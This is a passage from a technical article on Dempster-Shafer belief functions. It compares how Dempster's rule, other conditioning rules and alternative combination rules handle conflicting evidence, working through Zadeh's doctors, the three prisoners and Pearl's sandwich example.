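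The comparison with probability is less helpful once the zeros are gone because, as Dezert and colleagues point out, Dempster's rule and Bayes's rule disagree when the prior is informative. In the corrected example, the second doctor gives meningitis 0.01. If the prior probability was 0.01 for a tumour and 0.495 for each of the other two illnesses, multiplying the reports and dividing by the prior gives 0.0099/0.495 = 0.02 for meningitis and 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 for the tumour. After rescaling, the tumour has a probability of 1/3, whereas Dempster's rule gives it 0.01. Dempster's rule treats each doctor's 0.01 as separate evidence against a tumour, although neither doctor's evidence counted against it, since both left it at its prior value.

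A defender of the rule can reply that these reports aren't independent, because both already include the same prior. This reply fits the general position of Shafer, who recalls answering critics in 1990 and 1992. He regards Bayesian conditioning as a special case of Dempster's rule that requires the same kind of judgement about independence, which the mathematics cannot supply. For the doctors, this would mean entering the frequency of each illness once, as a separate report, and combining it with what each examination added. The reply defends the rule but narrows its use, since doctors usually report a diagnosis that already takes the frequency of the illness into account.

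### Later uses of the example

Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit in which three lamps stand for the diagnoses and two branches for the doctors. With only the first branch on, the currents through the lamps are about 32.5, 0 and 3.6 milliamperes, which matches a report of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The second branch alone gives 0, 32.5 and 3.6. With both on, a circuit simulator gives 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9, which are shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. These shares are the averages of the two reports, and Dezert and colleagues conclude that the rule's prediction fails.

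But the branches feed the same lamps, so their currents add, and adding equal totals amounts to averaging. A zero in this circuit means that one branch sends no current to a lamp, though the other may still light it, whereas a doctor's zero means that the patient does not have the illness. According to Tammet and colleagues, averaging is correct when only one of several alternative cases applies. Averaging would suit the doctors if a clerk had mixed up two patients' files and each report was equally likely to be the one about someone else.

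Zadeh's numbers remain a standard test. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (December 2025), which proposes possibility theory as a foundation for reliable AI, repeats the calculation and calls the result "dictatorial" because the rule turns insignificant agreement into complete certainty. It then assesses each diagnosis from each doctor's report separately instead of combining the reports mechanically. But attributing the certainty to agreement overlooks the diagnoses the doctors ruled out. Those exclusions would produce the same certainty even if the doctors had expressed no opinion about how likely a tumour was.

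*A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (He, 2025) also starts its numerical examples with these figures and attributes problems under high conflict to normalization. Its method first redistributes the conflicting mass, which for these reports gives nearly their plain average, and then combines the result with itself by Dempster's rule. Its formulas give meningitis and concussion almost 0.5 each and the tumour about 0.0002. This avoids the odd verdict but lowers belief in a tumour far below the 0.01 that both doctors gave it.

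## Learning that an event occurred: Dempster conditioning and other updating rules

Zadeh's doctors each ruled out a diagnosis with certainty. A report that consists only of such a certainty puts mass 1 on a single set B. Combining this report with an earlier mass function is called Dempster conditioning, and it is a way to update on learning that B occurred.

The rule deletes every focal set that lies outside B, cuts every other focal set C down to C ∩ B, and rescales. The deleted mass is the earlier belief in not-B, so

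K = Bel(not-B) = 1 − Pl(B).

For a hypothesis E, the new bounds are

Pl(E | B) = Pl(E ∩ B) / Pl(B) and Bel(E | B) = 1 − Pl(not-E | B).

Dempster conditioning is ordinary conditional probability when every focal set has one member. With larger focal sets, other ways to condition can give very different answers. Gong and Meng compare three conditioning rules in a 2021 *Statistical Science* article, published with several replies.

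### Three ways to condition

The alternatives to Dempster conditioning start from the set of probability distributions that fit between the earlier bounds. The generalized Bayes rule conditions each of these distributions on B and takes the lowest and highest results as the new interval. The probability of E given B is lowest when E ∩ B has as little probability as possible and not-E ∩ B has as much as possible. The new lower bound is therefore

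Bel(E ∩ B) / (Bel(E ∩ B) + Pl(not-E ∩ B)),

a formula that Gong and Meng take from Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern. The geometric rule keeps only the focal sets that lie entirely inside B and rescales their masses.

The three rules disagree about the pre-election poll discussed earlier. Learning a voter's party, whichever it is, changes the interval for a vote for Clinton from [0.3, 0.7] to one of the following:

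| Rule | Interval for a vote for Clinton, given either party |
| --- | --- |
| Dempster conditioning | [0.286, 0.714] |
| Generalized Bayes | [0.167, 0.833] |
| Geometric | [0.333, 0.667] |

The rules differ in how they treat respondents who didn't state a party. When we learn that a voter is a Democrat, Dempster conditioning counts all of these respondents as Democrats, because their answers don't rule that out. The geometric rule counts none of them. Generalized Bayes allows any division, so its interval always contains the other two rules' intervals.

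We can also describe the first two rules as conditioning only part of the permitted set. Dempster conditioning uses the distributions that give B its highest possible probability, and the geometric rule uses those that give B its lowest. In *Comment*, Augustin and Schollmeyer similarly characterize all three rules through sets of conditional probabilities and suggest compromises between them.

Generalized Bayes dilates the interval even more than Dempster conditioning does. The geometric rule instead contracts it, meaning that every possible answer gives a narrower interval inside the old one. Gong and Meng prove that if a question with two answers dilates the interval for a hypothesis under Dempster conditioning, it contracts that interval under the geometric rule, and vice versa.

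### The three prisoners

Three prisoners, whom Shafer calls Art, Bob and Carl, are awaiting execution. In Gong and Meng's version, the authorities have chosen one of them at random for parole. Art asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. The guard knows who will get parole and can't lie, so he has a choice only if it is Art. The masses are:

- 1/3 on "Art gets parole, and the guard names Bob or Carl"
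- 1/3 on "Bob gets parole, and the guard names Carl"
- 1/3 on "Carl gets parole, and the guard names Bob".

Before the guard speaks, Art's chance of living is exactly 1/3. If the guard names Bob, this excludes the second focal set, so K is 1/3. Rescaling divides the other two masses by 2/3, and Art's chance becomes exactly 1/2. Naming Carl instead excludes the third focal set and also raises Art's chance to exactly 1/2. Either answer pushes the plausibility of Art living past its earlier limit of 1/3, by the largest factor that this amount of conflict allows.

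This leads to a sure loss, because Art's probability of living rises whichever answer the guard gives. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Art lives, and Art trades at prices based on his current probability. Before the guard speaks, he values the ticket at about 33 cents and is willing to sell it for 35. After either answer, he values it at 50 cents and is willing to buy it back for 45. He then loses 10 cents whether or not he lives.

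No single guard could justify both increases. Let d be the probability that the guard names Bob if Art gets parole. By ordinary conditioning, Art's chance of living is

d / (1 + d) if the guard names Bob, and (1 − d) / (2 − d) if he names Carl.

The first is 1/2 only if d = 1, meaning that the guard names Bob whenever he has a choice, and the second is 1/2 only if d = 0, meaning that he names Carl whenever he has a choice. For any fixed d, the average of Art's two chances, weighted by how often the guard gives each answer, is 1/3. For example, a guard who always prefers to name Bob does so two-thirds of the time, which leaves Art with a chance of 1/2. The rest of the time he names Carl, and Art knows that he will die.

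The other rules give different answers:

| Rule or assumption | Art's chance if the guard names Bob | Art's chance if he names Carl | Value of d used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster conditioning | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 after "Bob", 0 after "Carl" |
| Geometric | 0 | 0 | 0 after "Bob", 1 after "Carl" |
| Generalized Bayes | [0, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Guard chooses at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

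The geometric rule also leads to a sure loss, in the opposite direction. Generalized Bayes avoids a sure loss but replaces an exact probability with an interval that extends on both sides of it. So all three rules withdraw a bound, including the two that don't use Dempster's normalization. The only update that keeps Art's chance at 1/3 assumes that d is 1/2, and nothing in the story supports that assumption.

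According to Gong and Meng, whether sure loss or dilation is worse depends on what the bounds are for. If they are prices for bets, sure loss is unacceptable, while dilation only means that the bettor declines more bets. For someone estimating an unknown probability, dilation is more troubling, because gathering information is supposed to make an estimate more precise.

Gong and Meng also let Art swap identities with Carl after the guard names Bob. Under generalized Bayes, Carl's interval is [1/2, 1] and Art's is [0, 1/2], so swapping cannot lower Art's chance of survival. They say all three rules support the swap, but Dempster conditioning gives both prisoners a probability of 1/2, so under that rule Art has no reason to give up anything, however small, to swap. Yet if Art always swaps, he lives whenever he was not originally chosen for parole, which happens two times in three however the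 guard chooses whom to name.

### Bias in what the guard reveals

Shafer responds that neither Bayesian conditioning nor Dempster's rule is legitimate here. Both require that the choice of what to reveal is not systematically biased, but the guard never names Art, whatever the truth is, so the news always leaves Art among the possible survivors. Two independent witnesses satisfy the requirement much more easily, because what one says doesn't depend on whether the other is reliable.

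Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, draws the broader conclusion from such puzzles that updating on B is justified only if a protocol, a specification of what the reasoner might learn and when, included B among the possibilities. For example, three yes-or-no observations made in a fixed order define 8 possible histories and 256 events. Only 15 of these events could be all that someone knows at some stage, so a method for updating on any of the 256 is too broad. Shafer regards this as a reason to have methods for combining unexpected evidence, such as Dempster's rule, alongside models with updating rules.

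Judea Pearl agrees that protocols matter but considers them a problem for belief functions. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, he imagines that the prisoner questions 1,000 guards, none of whom knows about the others. Suppose that in the parole story they all name Bob. It would be a strange coincidence that nobody named Carl, unless Carl is the one getting parole and they couldn't name him. If each guard chose at random when free to choose, Art's chance of parole would be practically 0.

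Dempster conditioning still gives 1/2, because every pattern of answers is possible if Art gets parole. The generalized Bayes interval also remains [0, 1/2], because the permitted distributions include some in which all the guards prefer to name Bob. To use the coincidence as evidence, the reasoner needs some assumption about how the guards choose.

Pearl also asks for a precise test that would forbid Dempster's rule in the prisoners' case without forbidding its practical uses. Shafer's test is whether a random draw determined the answer itself, as it did for the prisoners, or only the reliability of the evidence, as it did for a witness like Betty. Pearl finds this distinction hard to define and to apply.

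### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

The prisoners' case involves conflict, but Dempster conditioning can be controversial even without it. Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman in which a great boxer fights a great wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. We know nothing about who will win, so the mass function puts 1/2 on "heads, and either fighter wins" and 1/2 on "tails, and either fighter wins". The interval for the boxer winning is [0, 1].

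A witness then tells us that the results matched, meaning either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Both focal sets overlap this event, so K is 0 and no rescaling is needed. The first focal set shrinks to "heads, boxer" and the second to "tails, wrestler". The interval for the boxer winning narrows from [0, 1] to exactly 1/2, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

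This update is monotonic by Yager's definition. But the boxer's interval would also have narrowed to exactly 1/2 if the witness had said the results did not match. This is contraction, which Gong and Meng consider as unsettling as dilation. If every possible answer leads to 1/2, it is hard to see why the reasoner had to wait for an answer.

A calculation shows what is wrong with the result. Suppose the coin and the fight are independent and the boxer's chance of winning is p. The probability that the boxer won, given that the results matched, is

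(p/2) / (p/2 + (1 − p)/2) = p.

Learning that the results matched therefore doesn't change the probability that the boxer won. If a win was almost certain before, it still is. For independent events, the new value of 1/2 is correct only if p was already 1/2.

The same calculation gives p as the new probability of heads. Since p could be anything, generalized Bayes leaves the boxer's interval at [0, 1] and widens the coin's exact 1/2 to [0, 1]. This is dilation, because the coin's interval also becomes [0, 1] if the results did not match. The calculation makes the widening easier to accept, since someone who knows only that the coin matched the fight, and has no idea who won, has lost a good reason to rely on the coin's fairness. The geometric rule gives no answer, because neither focal set lies entirely inside the event that the results matched.

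Gong and Meng point out that the witness might have meant that the coin determined who won, with heads guaranteeing a win for the boxer. In that case the boxer's chance was 1/2, and Dempster conditioning gives the right answer. Generalized Bayes gives the right answer on the more natural reading, in which the witness happened to see two results that matched.

### The cost of avoiding sure loss

Gong and Meng prove that generalized Bayes never produces sure loss or contraction. In *Rejoinder* (2021), they add that it is the only coherent updating rule in this sense but has an equally serious flaw. If the interval for a hypothesis starts at [0, 1], some permitted distributions give the hypothesis probability 0 and others give it 1. Conditioning leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the interval remains [0, 1] however much evidence arrives. The geometric rule has the same limitation. Dempster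 conditioning can start from total ignorance and reach a definite answer, as it did for the boxer, but it can also produce a sure loss.

The replies to their article differ on how much this matters. Wheeler, in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, says the theory of lower previsions, which is built around coherence, avoids all of these anomalies except dilation. Liu and Martin (2021), in *Comment*, propose their own framework, inferential models, which avoids sure loss and still gives useful inferences. Gong and Meng answer that Liu and Martin's requirement for valid inference can leave total ignorance as the only solution.

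Generalized Bayes has a further drawback when the reasoner keeps only the bounds. Take a frame {a, b, c, d} with mass 1/4 on each of {a}, {b}, {c} and {c, d}. Suppose we learn that the answer is a or b. Every permitted distribution gives a and b the same probability, so the probability of a becomes exactly 1/2. Now suppose we learn this in two steps, first that the answer is not d and then that it is not c. After the first step, the intervals for a and b are both [1/4, 1/3]. If we keep only these bounds and apply the rule again, the interval for a becomes [0.429, 0.571], because the bounds don't show that a and b are equally probable. Dempster conditioning gives exactly 1/2 by either route.

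Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, criticizes generalized Bayes for this dependence on the order of the evidence. Shafer replies that keeping the whole set of distributions would remove the dependence. He also doubts that the order should be irrelevant, since a protocol specifies the order in which someone can learn things.

### Pearl's sandwich principle

Pearl's main objection to updating belief functions is that it violates what he calls the sandwich principle. Under this principle, the degree of belief in a claim should lie between the degree of belief assuming B and the degree of belief assuming not-B. In the prisoners' case it doesn't, because belief starts at 1/3 and either answer raises it to 1/2.

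In Pearl's own example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a fair coin and guesses ham for heads and turkey for tails. Paul reasons that he has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich it is, so he doesn't need to know. But the belief that he will win is 0, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win. If Mary tells him the sandwich is ham, the belief rises to 1/2, because heads now guarantees a win. It also rises to 1/2 if she tells him it is turkey.

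The masses have the same structure as in the boxer example, and K is again 0. Pearl concludes that the cause is that belief is a probability of provability, not normalization. Learning the filling makes a proof possible without making a win more likely.

Someone who acted on belief alone would then pay for useless information. Paul would sell his claim to the prize for $100 before Mary spoke and buy it back for $400 after either answer. He could avoid this loss by also considering plausibility. His initial interval is [0, 1], so a cautious bettor would not sell for $100. This precaution doesn't help in the prisoners' case, because both initial bounds are 1/3.

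Shafer rejects the sandwich principle as a general rule of reasoning. He argues that it is appealing only when the reasoner knows that the news will be either B or not-B. If other answers are also possible, what would happen after those two matters less. Shafer cites Wilson's observation that conditioning sets of distributions violates the principle too. Generalized Bayes, for example, lowers Art's lower bound from 1/3 to 0 after either answer.

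Pearl grants Wilson's point but shows that generalized Bayes obeys a weaker principle, that the original interval always lies between the lowest new lower bound and the highest new upper bound. Dempster conditioning violates even this, since both of Art's new bounds are 1/2 after either answer. Shafer's first argument doesn't help with the sandwich example, because Paul knows that Mary will say either ham or turkey. Shafer concedes that in such cases, knowing the possible answers may not be enough to justify conditioning when the probabilities are incomplete.

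Philippe Smets defends the low initial belief with another example, which Pearl reports. One of three suspects will commit a murder, and each independently chooses a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife with probability 0.8. If we don't know who the killer will be, the belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2³ = 0.008, the probability that all three choose guns. Learning who it is raises the belief to 0.2, whichever suspect it is. Smets argues that 0.008 is reasonable because whoever selects the killer might look at the weapons first and prefer knives. Pearl replies that we may know the selection came before the choice of weapons, and asks how a belief function could include this knowledge.

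In the sandwich example, no belief function can represent both total ignorance about the filling and a fair coin toss that is independent of it. If the toss is independent of the filling, then heads, tails, a right guess by Peter and a wrong guess each have probability 1/2. A belief function that gives 1/2 to each of these four events must put all its mass on single combinations, such as "heads, ham". Belief in ham and belief in turkey then add up to 1, but total ignorance would make both 0.

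Smets's defence also doesn't explain the jump after the news. If Mary made the sandwich first, Paul's chance is 1/2 both before and after she tells him the filling. If she saw the coin first and wanted Peter to guess wrong, it is 0 both before and after, because a ham sandwich would mean that the coin had landed tails. Dempster conditioning combines the 0 from the second case with the 1/2 from the first. This withdraws no bounds, so a monotonic update can still be unreasonable.

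## Rules that assign conflicting mass differently

Dempster's rule deletes the conflicting mass and rescales the rest. Other rules assign this mass to a particular set, and some form the products differently. None of them can keep all the bounds of the two witnesses, because those bounds are incompatible. Several rules that seem more cautious than Dempster's rule reduce belief in *a* even further.

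### Four alternatives to rescaling

Yager discusses four alternatives. Yager's own rule, from 1987, assigns the product of the masses of two disjoint focal sets to the whole frame, on the view that contradictory reports leave us ignorant. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed assigning it to the union of the two sets, which assumes that at least one source is right. A priority rule assigns it to the first report's focal set. The fourth alternative takes a weighted average of the two mass functions instead of multiplying masses.

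In the two-witness example, the conflicting mass is 0.4. The rules give these results:

| Rule | Mass on {a} | Mass on {b} | Mass on {a, b} | Mass on X | Interval for a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 | [0.667, 0.833] |
| Yager | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | [0.4, 0.9] |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | [0.4, 0.9] |
| Equal averaging | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 | [0.4, 0.75] |
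| Priority to the first witness | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | [0.8, 0.9] |

Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule and averaging all halve the first witness's lower bound of 0.8. They also raise the plausibility of a well above the second witness's limit of 0.5.

For Yager's rule, this is no accident of the numbers. Dempster's rule divides each surviving mass by 1 − K. If we then discount the result by K, we multiply each mass by 1 − K again and move K to the frame, which gives exactly the masses of Yager's rule. So for every hypothesis E other than ∅ and X,

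Bel_Yager(E) = (1 − K) · Bel_Dempster(E)

Pl_Yager(E) = (1 − K) · Pl_Dempster(E) + K.

Yager's interval therefore always contains Dempster's, and Yager's rule withdraws every bound that Dempster's rule withdraws.

Yager's rule can also withdraw other belief bounds. The first witness alone gives {a, b} a belief of 0.8. Dempster's rule raises this to 0.833, and Dubois and Prade's rule raises it to 0.9. Yager's rule lowers it to 0.5 because it assigns the conflicting mass of 0.4 to the whole frame, which includes c. Dubois and Prade's rule assigns that mass to {a, b}, which suits this example better because the witnesses disagree only about a and b. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) similarly objects that Yager's rule dilutes belief into the whole frame, and redistributes the conflict to selected sets of answers instead.

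Evidence that is certain causes more trouble for both rules. Suppose that after the first witness names a, we learn for certain that the answer is not a. The conflict is 0.8, and the union of {a} and {b, c} is X, so both rules put 0.8 on X and only 0.2 on {b, c}. The plausibility of a is then 0.8, although we know that a is false. In Zadeh's example, the first doctor is certain of "meningitis or tumour", but Yager's rule lowers belief in it from 1 to 0.0001. If we used Dempster conditioning for certain evidence and Yager's rule for everything else, a denial of a from a 99.9% reliable source would leave the plausibility of a at about 0.8, while a denial from a fully reliable source would reduce it to 0.

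Neither rule is associative, so the result can depend on the order of the reports. The third witness from before is 80% reliable and also names a. If this witness speaks last, belief in a rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If the third witness speaks before the second, belief in a rises to 0.96 and then falls to 0.48. Both rules give these figures, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.923 in either order. A reasoner can avoid this dependence on order by storing all the reports and reassigning the conflicting mass once at the end, which gives a belief in a of 0.48.

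Yager's masses fit some situations, such as the two independent searches that Tammet and colleagues describe, where one text can contain passages for and against a claim. Someone who treats such a text as undecided should give the claim 0.4, its negation 0.1 and leave 0.5 open. But for the witnesses, the corresponding case is impossible, so it gives no reason to remain undecided.

Averaging lowers belief even when nobody disagrees. If the second witness had known nothing and put all the mass on X, belief in a under equal weights would still be 0.4, the same as when the second witness names b. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because belief in a is 0.8 times the first witness's weight and stays at 0.8 only if the second witness gets no weight. *FNBT* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant by Murphy that averages the reports and then combines the average with itself by Dempster's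 rule. When the second witness names b, doing this once gives the interval [0.55, 0.703] for a, so belief is still lower than under Dempster's rule alone.

### Why no destination preserves both reports

Yager also explains why choosing a different set to receive the conflicting mass cannot solve the problem. Suppose one report supports A with mass α and the other supports a disjoint set B with mass β. Before we assign the conflicting mass αβ, belief in A is α(1 − β). Restoring it to α requires assigning all of αβ to a subset of A, and restoring belief in B to β requires assigning all of it to a subset of B. Because A and B are disjoint, only the empty set is a subset of both.

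The priority rule satisfies the first condition but not the second. It assigns every product to a subset of the first report's focal set, so its result always entails the first report. In the example, belief in a stays at 0.8, but belief in b falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Giving priority to the second witness produces [0.4, 0.5] for a and keeps belief in b at 0.5.

Yager describes this as a form of discounting in which the second report loses weight only where it conflicts with the first. That is reasonable if the first report is an established finding and the second a rumour. But with two ordinary witnesses, the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 already reflect how much more the first should be trusted, and they do not justify settling every contradiction in that witness's favour.

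In Yager's argument, the products are fixed and only the assignment of the conflicting mass varies. A rule that changes the products can sometimes preserve both reports.

### Leaving the conflict on the empty set

Philippe Smets's transferable belief model lets conflicting mass stay on the empty set. In his 1992 paper *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013), Smets interprets belief in a hypothesis as the support given to it but not also to its negation. Mass on the empty set supports both, so it counts towards neither belief nor plausibility.

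The two witnesses then give the interval [0.4, 0.5] for a, and even belief in X is only 0.6. The plausibility of a no longer exceeds the second witness's limit, but belief in a falls from 0.667 under Dempster's rule to 0.4.

Adding the 0.4 on the empty set back to the belief would restore the first witness's 0.8. This sum, the quasi-support, never falls but produces crossed bounds. Pichon and Denœux (2010) define both measures in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* and say that belief is easier to interpret, while the sum plays a more technical role. Whether the model is monotonic depends on which measure we use. Yager calls unnormalized combination monotonic, but mentions the drawback that the plausibility of X is no longer 1.

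One of Smets's two arguments against rescaling is that plausibility represents the most support a hypothesis could ever receive, so new evidence must not raise it. Smets concedes that this argument depends on a particular definition of plausibility.

The other argument concerns mixtures. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two reports we adopt. One puts mass 0.5 on each of {a} and {b}, and the other puts mass 1 on {c}. We then learn that the answer is not a. Smets requires the same result whether we average the reports before or after updating on this. Without rescaling, both orders give 0.25 to {b}, 0.5 to {c} and 0.25 to the empty set. With rescaling, averaging first gives 1/3 to {b} and 2/3 to {c}, but updating first gives 1/2 to each. Smets proves that the two orders agree in general only if the conflicting mass is not shared among the remaining answers.

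Ordinary probability also fails this requirement. The answer was twice as likely not to be a if the coin selected the second report, so learning that it is not a should lower the probability that the coin selected the first from 1/2 to 1/3. Averaging the updated reports with weights 1/3 and 2/3 gives b probability 1/3 and c probability 2/3, as Dempster's rule does. Smets's requirement keeps the coin's probabilities fixed even though we have learned something about how it landed.

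The transferable belief model also normalizes when someone has to act. It turns masses into betting probabilities by rescaling them and dividing each one equally among the members of its set, as *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) explains. The two witnesses give a betting probability of 0.667 + 0.167/3 = 0.722 for a, down from 0.867 after the first witness alone. The model keeps a record of the conflict until the decision, but the conflict then lowers the probability of a to the same number that Dempster's rule followed by the same division would give.

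### Conflict and missing answers

According to Smets, mass on the empty set may arise because the evidence contradicts itself or because the frame omits the true answer, which the reasoner never thought of. Smets recommends reconsidering the evidence when this mass is large, perhaps by discounting the least reliable source, but says that the model does not determine how to do this.

The second cause, an answer missing from the frame, can arise only with some frames. A frame that lists every combination of truth values for a set of propositions has no missing answers. Cattaneo says that the open-world assumption, which allows for missing answers, does not make sense for such frames. Smets likewise connects missing answers with frames that someone has compiled by listing the possibilities they can think of.

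A missing answer would be a strange explanation for the conflict between the two witnesses. If the true answer is not a, b or c, both witnesses named a wrong answer, so both are unreliable. But the 0.4 on the empty set comes from the case in which both are reliable. The case in which neither is reliable has a mass of 0.1, which is on X.

In the Los Alamos National Laboratory guide *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*, Skau, Bowers and colleagues (2025) separate missing answers from contradictions. They add focal sets of the form "anything except these answers", which include possibilities that nobody has listed. The empty set still represents contradiction, and they keep its mass at 0.

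Their version of Zadeh's example concerns a weather forecast. Alice rules out hail for certain, Bob rules out rain for certain, and each also rules out snow with mass 0.9. On a frame of only rain, snow and hail, Alice would support rain and Bob hail, with a conflict of 0.99. An open frame allows unlisted types such as sleet, so all their exclusions can be correct. Dempster's rule then puts 0.99 on "none of the listed types" and 0.01 on "neither rain nor hail". K is 0, so neither forecaster has to withdraw anything. This works because Alice and Bob, unlike the two witnesses, report exclusions.

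He and his colleagues complain that mass on the empty set does not identify which new category has appeared. They consider sources with different lists of possible answers, such as one classifier trained on the iris species *setosa* and *versicolor* and another trained on *versicolor* and *virginica*. They treat each report as rejecting only answers on that source's own list. If the first classifier gives *setosa* 0.9, this becomes 0.9 for "not *versicolor*", which leaves *virginica* possible.

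Suppose each classifier gives 0.9 to the species that only it knows and 0.1 to *versicolor*. Without the translation, Dempster's rule would make *versicolor* certain, as it did the tumour. After the translation, K is 0, and the combined masses are 0.81 on {*setosa*, *virginica*}, 0.09 on each of these species alone and 0.01 on *versicolor*. The interval for *setosa* is [0.09, 0.9]. The first classifier's lower bound of 0.9 is still lost, but the translation removes it before the reports are combined. That loss is reasonable for a classifier that has never seen *virginica*, since its 0.9 meant only that the flower looked more like *setosa* than *versicolor*.

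He and colleagues use the translation only if some focal set of one source is disjoint from every focal set of the other. Both witnesses leave mass on X, so the method would apply Dempster's rule to them without the translation.

### Minimizing the conflict

The rules so far, apart from averaging, multiply the masses as if the sources were independent. Cattaneo proposes a rule for sources whose independence is doubtful. It selects the distribution of mass over pairs of focal sets that has the least conflict while agreeing with both reports. If several distributions tie, it selects the one with the least specific result, which leaves the most mass on large sets. It then deletes the conflict and rescales the remaining mass.

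The rule withdraws a bound only when no belief function could keep them all. That is so for the two witnesses, whose smallest possible conflict is 0.3. The four cases then have these probabilities:

| Case | If independent | With minimum conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both reliable | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Only the first reliable | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Only the second reliable | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neither reliable | 0.1 | 0 |

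Deleting the first case and dividing by 0.7 gives a belief of 0.714 in a and 0.286 in b. Both are closer to the original 0.8 and 0.5 than the beliefs Dempster's rule gives.

But the intervals have shrunk to single points, and c has become impossible. To keep the conflict small, the rule assumes that whenever one witness is unreliable, the other is reliable. Neither witness was certain that the answer was a or b, and their reports give no reason to be certain that at least one of them is reliable.

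With less reliable witnesses, the rule can avoid withdrawals altogether. Suppose that the first names a with reliability 0.5 and the second names b with reliability 0.4:

| Hypothesis | First witness alone | Second witness alone | Dempster's rule | Minimum conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.6] | [0.375, 0.75] | [0.5, 0.6] |
| {b} | [0, 0.5] | [0.4, 1] | [0.25, 0.625] | [0.4, 0.5] |

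The two reliabilities add up to only 0.9, so it is possible that the witnesses are never both reliable. Minimizing the conflict puts 0.5 on {a}, 0.4 on {b} and 0.1 on X, which preserves all the bounds, whereas Dempster's rule withdraws the lower and upper bounds for both answers. By Wilson's argument, the minimum-conflict result would be right if the two reliabilities were assessed with the contradiction already taken into account. If they came from separate track records and the witnesses were independent, both witnesses would have been reliable in 20% of cases before we compared their statements, and Dempster's result would be right.

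The rule also chooses a different kind of dependence when the witnesses agree. If two witnesses with 80% reliability both name a, many distributions have no conflict. The rule picks the least specific one, which makes the witnesses reliable in exactly the same cases, so belief in a stays at 0.8 instead of rising to 0.96. The relation it assumes between the witnesses thus depends on what they say. The rule is better read as a policy of changing the reports as little as possible than as an estimate of how the witnesses are related.

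Cattaneo's strongest argument for this policy comes from hypothesis testing. Suppose we believe a theory to degree 0.5, and the theory gives rain a probability of 0.5. A report then gives rain the same probability. The report matches the prediction exactly, but treating the two as independent produces a conflict of 0.5 between them. Half of our mass is on the theory, so the total conflict is 0.25, and Dempster's rule lowers belief in the theory to (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.333. With minimum conflict, belief in the theory stays at 0.5. Cattaneo doubts that a correct theory's predictions could ever be independent of the evidence that results from its being correct.

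Minimizing the conflict gives the same result as Dempster's rule in Zadeh's example. For probability distributions, the minimizing rule takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each answer and rescales these values to sum to 1. The smaller probability is 0 for meningitis, 0 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour, so a tumour again becomes certain.

### The cost in associativity

Cattaneo's rule is idempotent, meaning that combining a report with itself changes nothing. This protects against counting the same evidence twice, but the drawback is that the order of combination matters. Suppose two witnesses are each 80% reliable, and one names a while the other names b. Minimizing the conflict gives each answer a belief of 0.5. Adding the first report again raises belief in a to 0.714, whereas belief in a would be 0.5 if we had combined the two copies of the first report before adding the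 opposing one.

No other choice of joint distribution would help. Cattaneo proves that a rule which distributes mass over pairs of focal sets, deletes the conflict and rescales cannot be both idempotent and associative. The same two witnesses show why:

1. Let M be the combination of the two opposed reports. They are equally strong, so M gives a and b the same belief, which is at most 0.5.
2. If the rule had both properties, adding the first report to M would have to return M, because it would only repeat evidence already included.
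3. Any conflict at this step would pair the first report's {a} with M's mass on {b}. Deleting it and rescaling would lower belief in b, so for M to remain unchanged there must be no conflict.
4. Without conflict, belief in a cannot be below the first report's 0.8. But in M it was at most 0.5.

Cattaneo suggests combining all the reports at once when there are more than two. This removes the dependence on order, but the reasoner has to keep every report.

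Denœux found a rule with both properties, the cautious rule, outside this family. If a report puts mass 1 − w on one set and w on the frame, then w is the chance that the report is uninformative. For two such reports about the same set, Dempster's rule multiplies the two values of w, while the cautious rule takes the smaller one. If two witnesses who are each 80% reliable both name a, each report has w = 0.2. Dempster's rule gives w = 0.04 and a belief of 0.96 in a, and the cautious rule gives w = 0.2 and a belief of 0.8.

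The cautious rule does not prevent withdrawals when witnesses disagree. The reports for a and b concern different sets, so there is no smaller value to choose. After normalization, a has the interval [0.667, 0.833], just as under Dempster's rule. Repeating the first report leaves the interval unchanged.

With more complicated mass functions, the cautious rule can raise belief even when the added report contains no information. Denœux breaks these functions down into simple reports, but some of these may have w above 1, which cancels support that the others would produce. One of his examples puts 0.3 on {a, b}, 0.5 on {b, c} and 0.2 on the frame. It breaks down into w = 0.4 for {a, b}, w = 2/7 for {b, c} and w = 7/4 for {b}. A report that contains no information has w = 1 for every set. Combining the two by the cautious rule lowers w for {b} from 7/4 to 1, which removes the cancellation and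 raises belief in b from 0 to 0.429.

For this reason, Pichon and Denœux require that an uninformative report leave every other report unchanged. They prove that, among rules that work on the values of w and meet this requirement, the unnormalized version of Dempster's rule adds the least information. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) points out another limitation of the cautious rule. The breakdown exists only if the report leaves some mass on the frame, so the rule cannot directly combine ordinary probability distributions, such as those of Zadeh's doctors.

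### Practical comparisons

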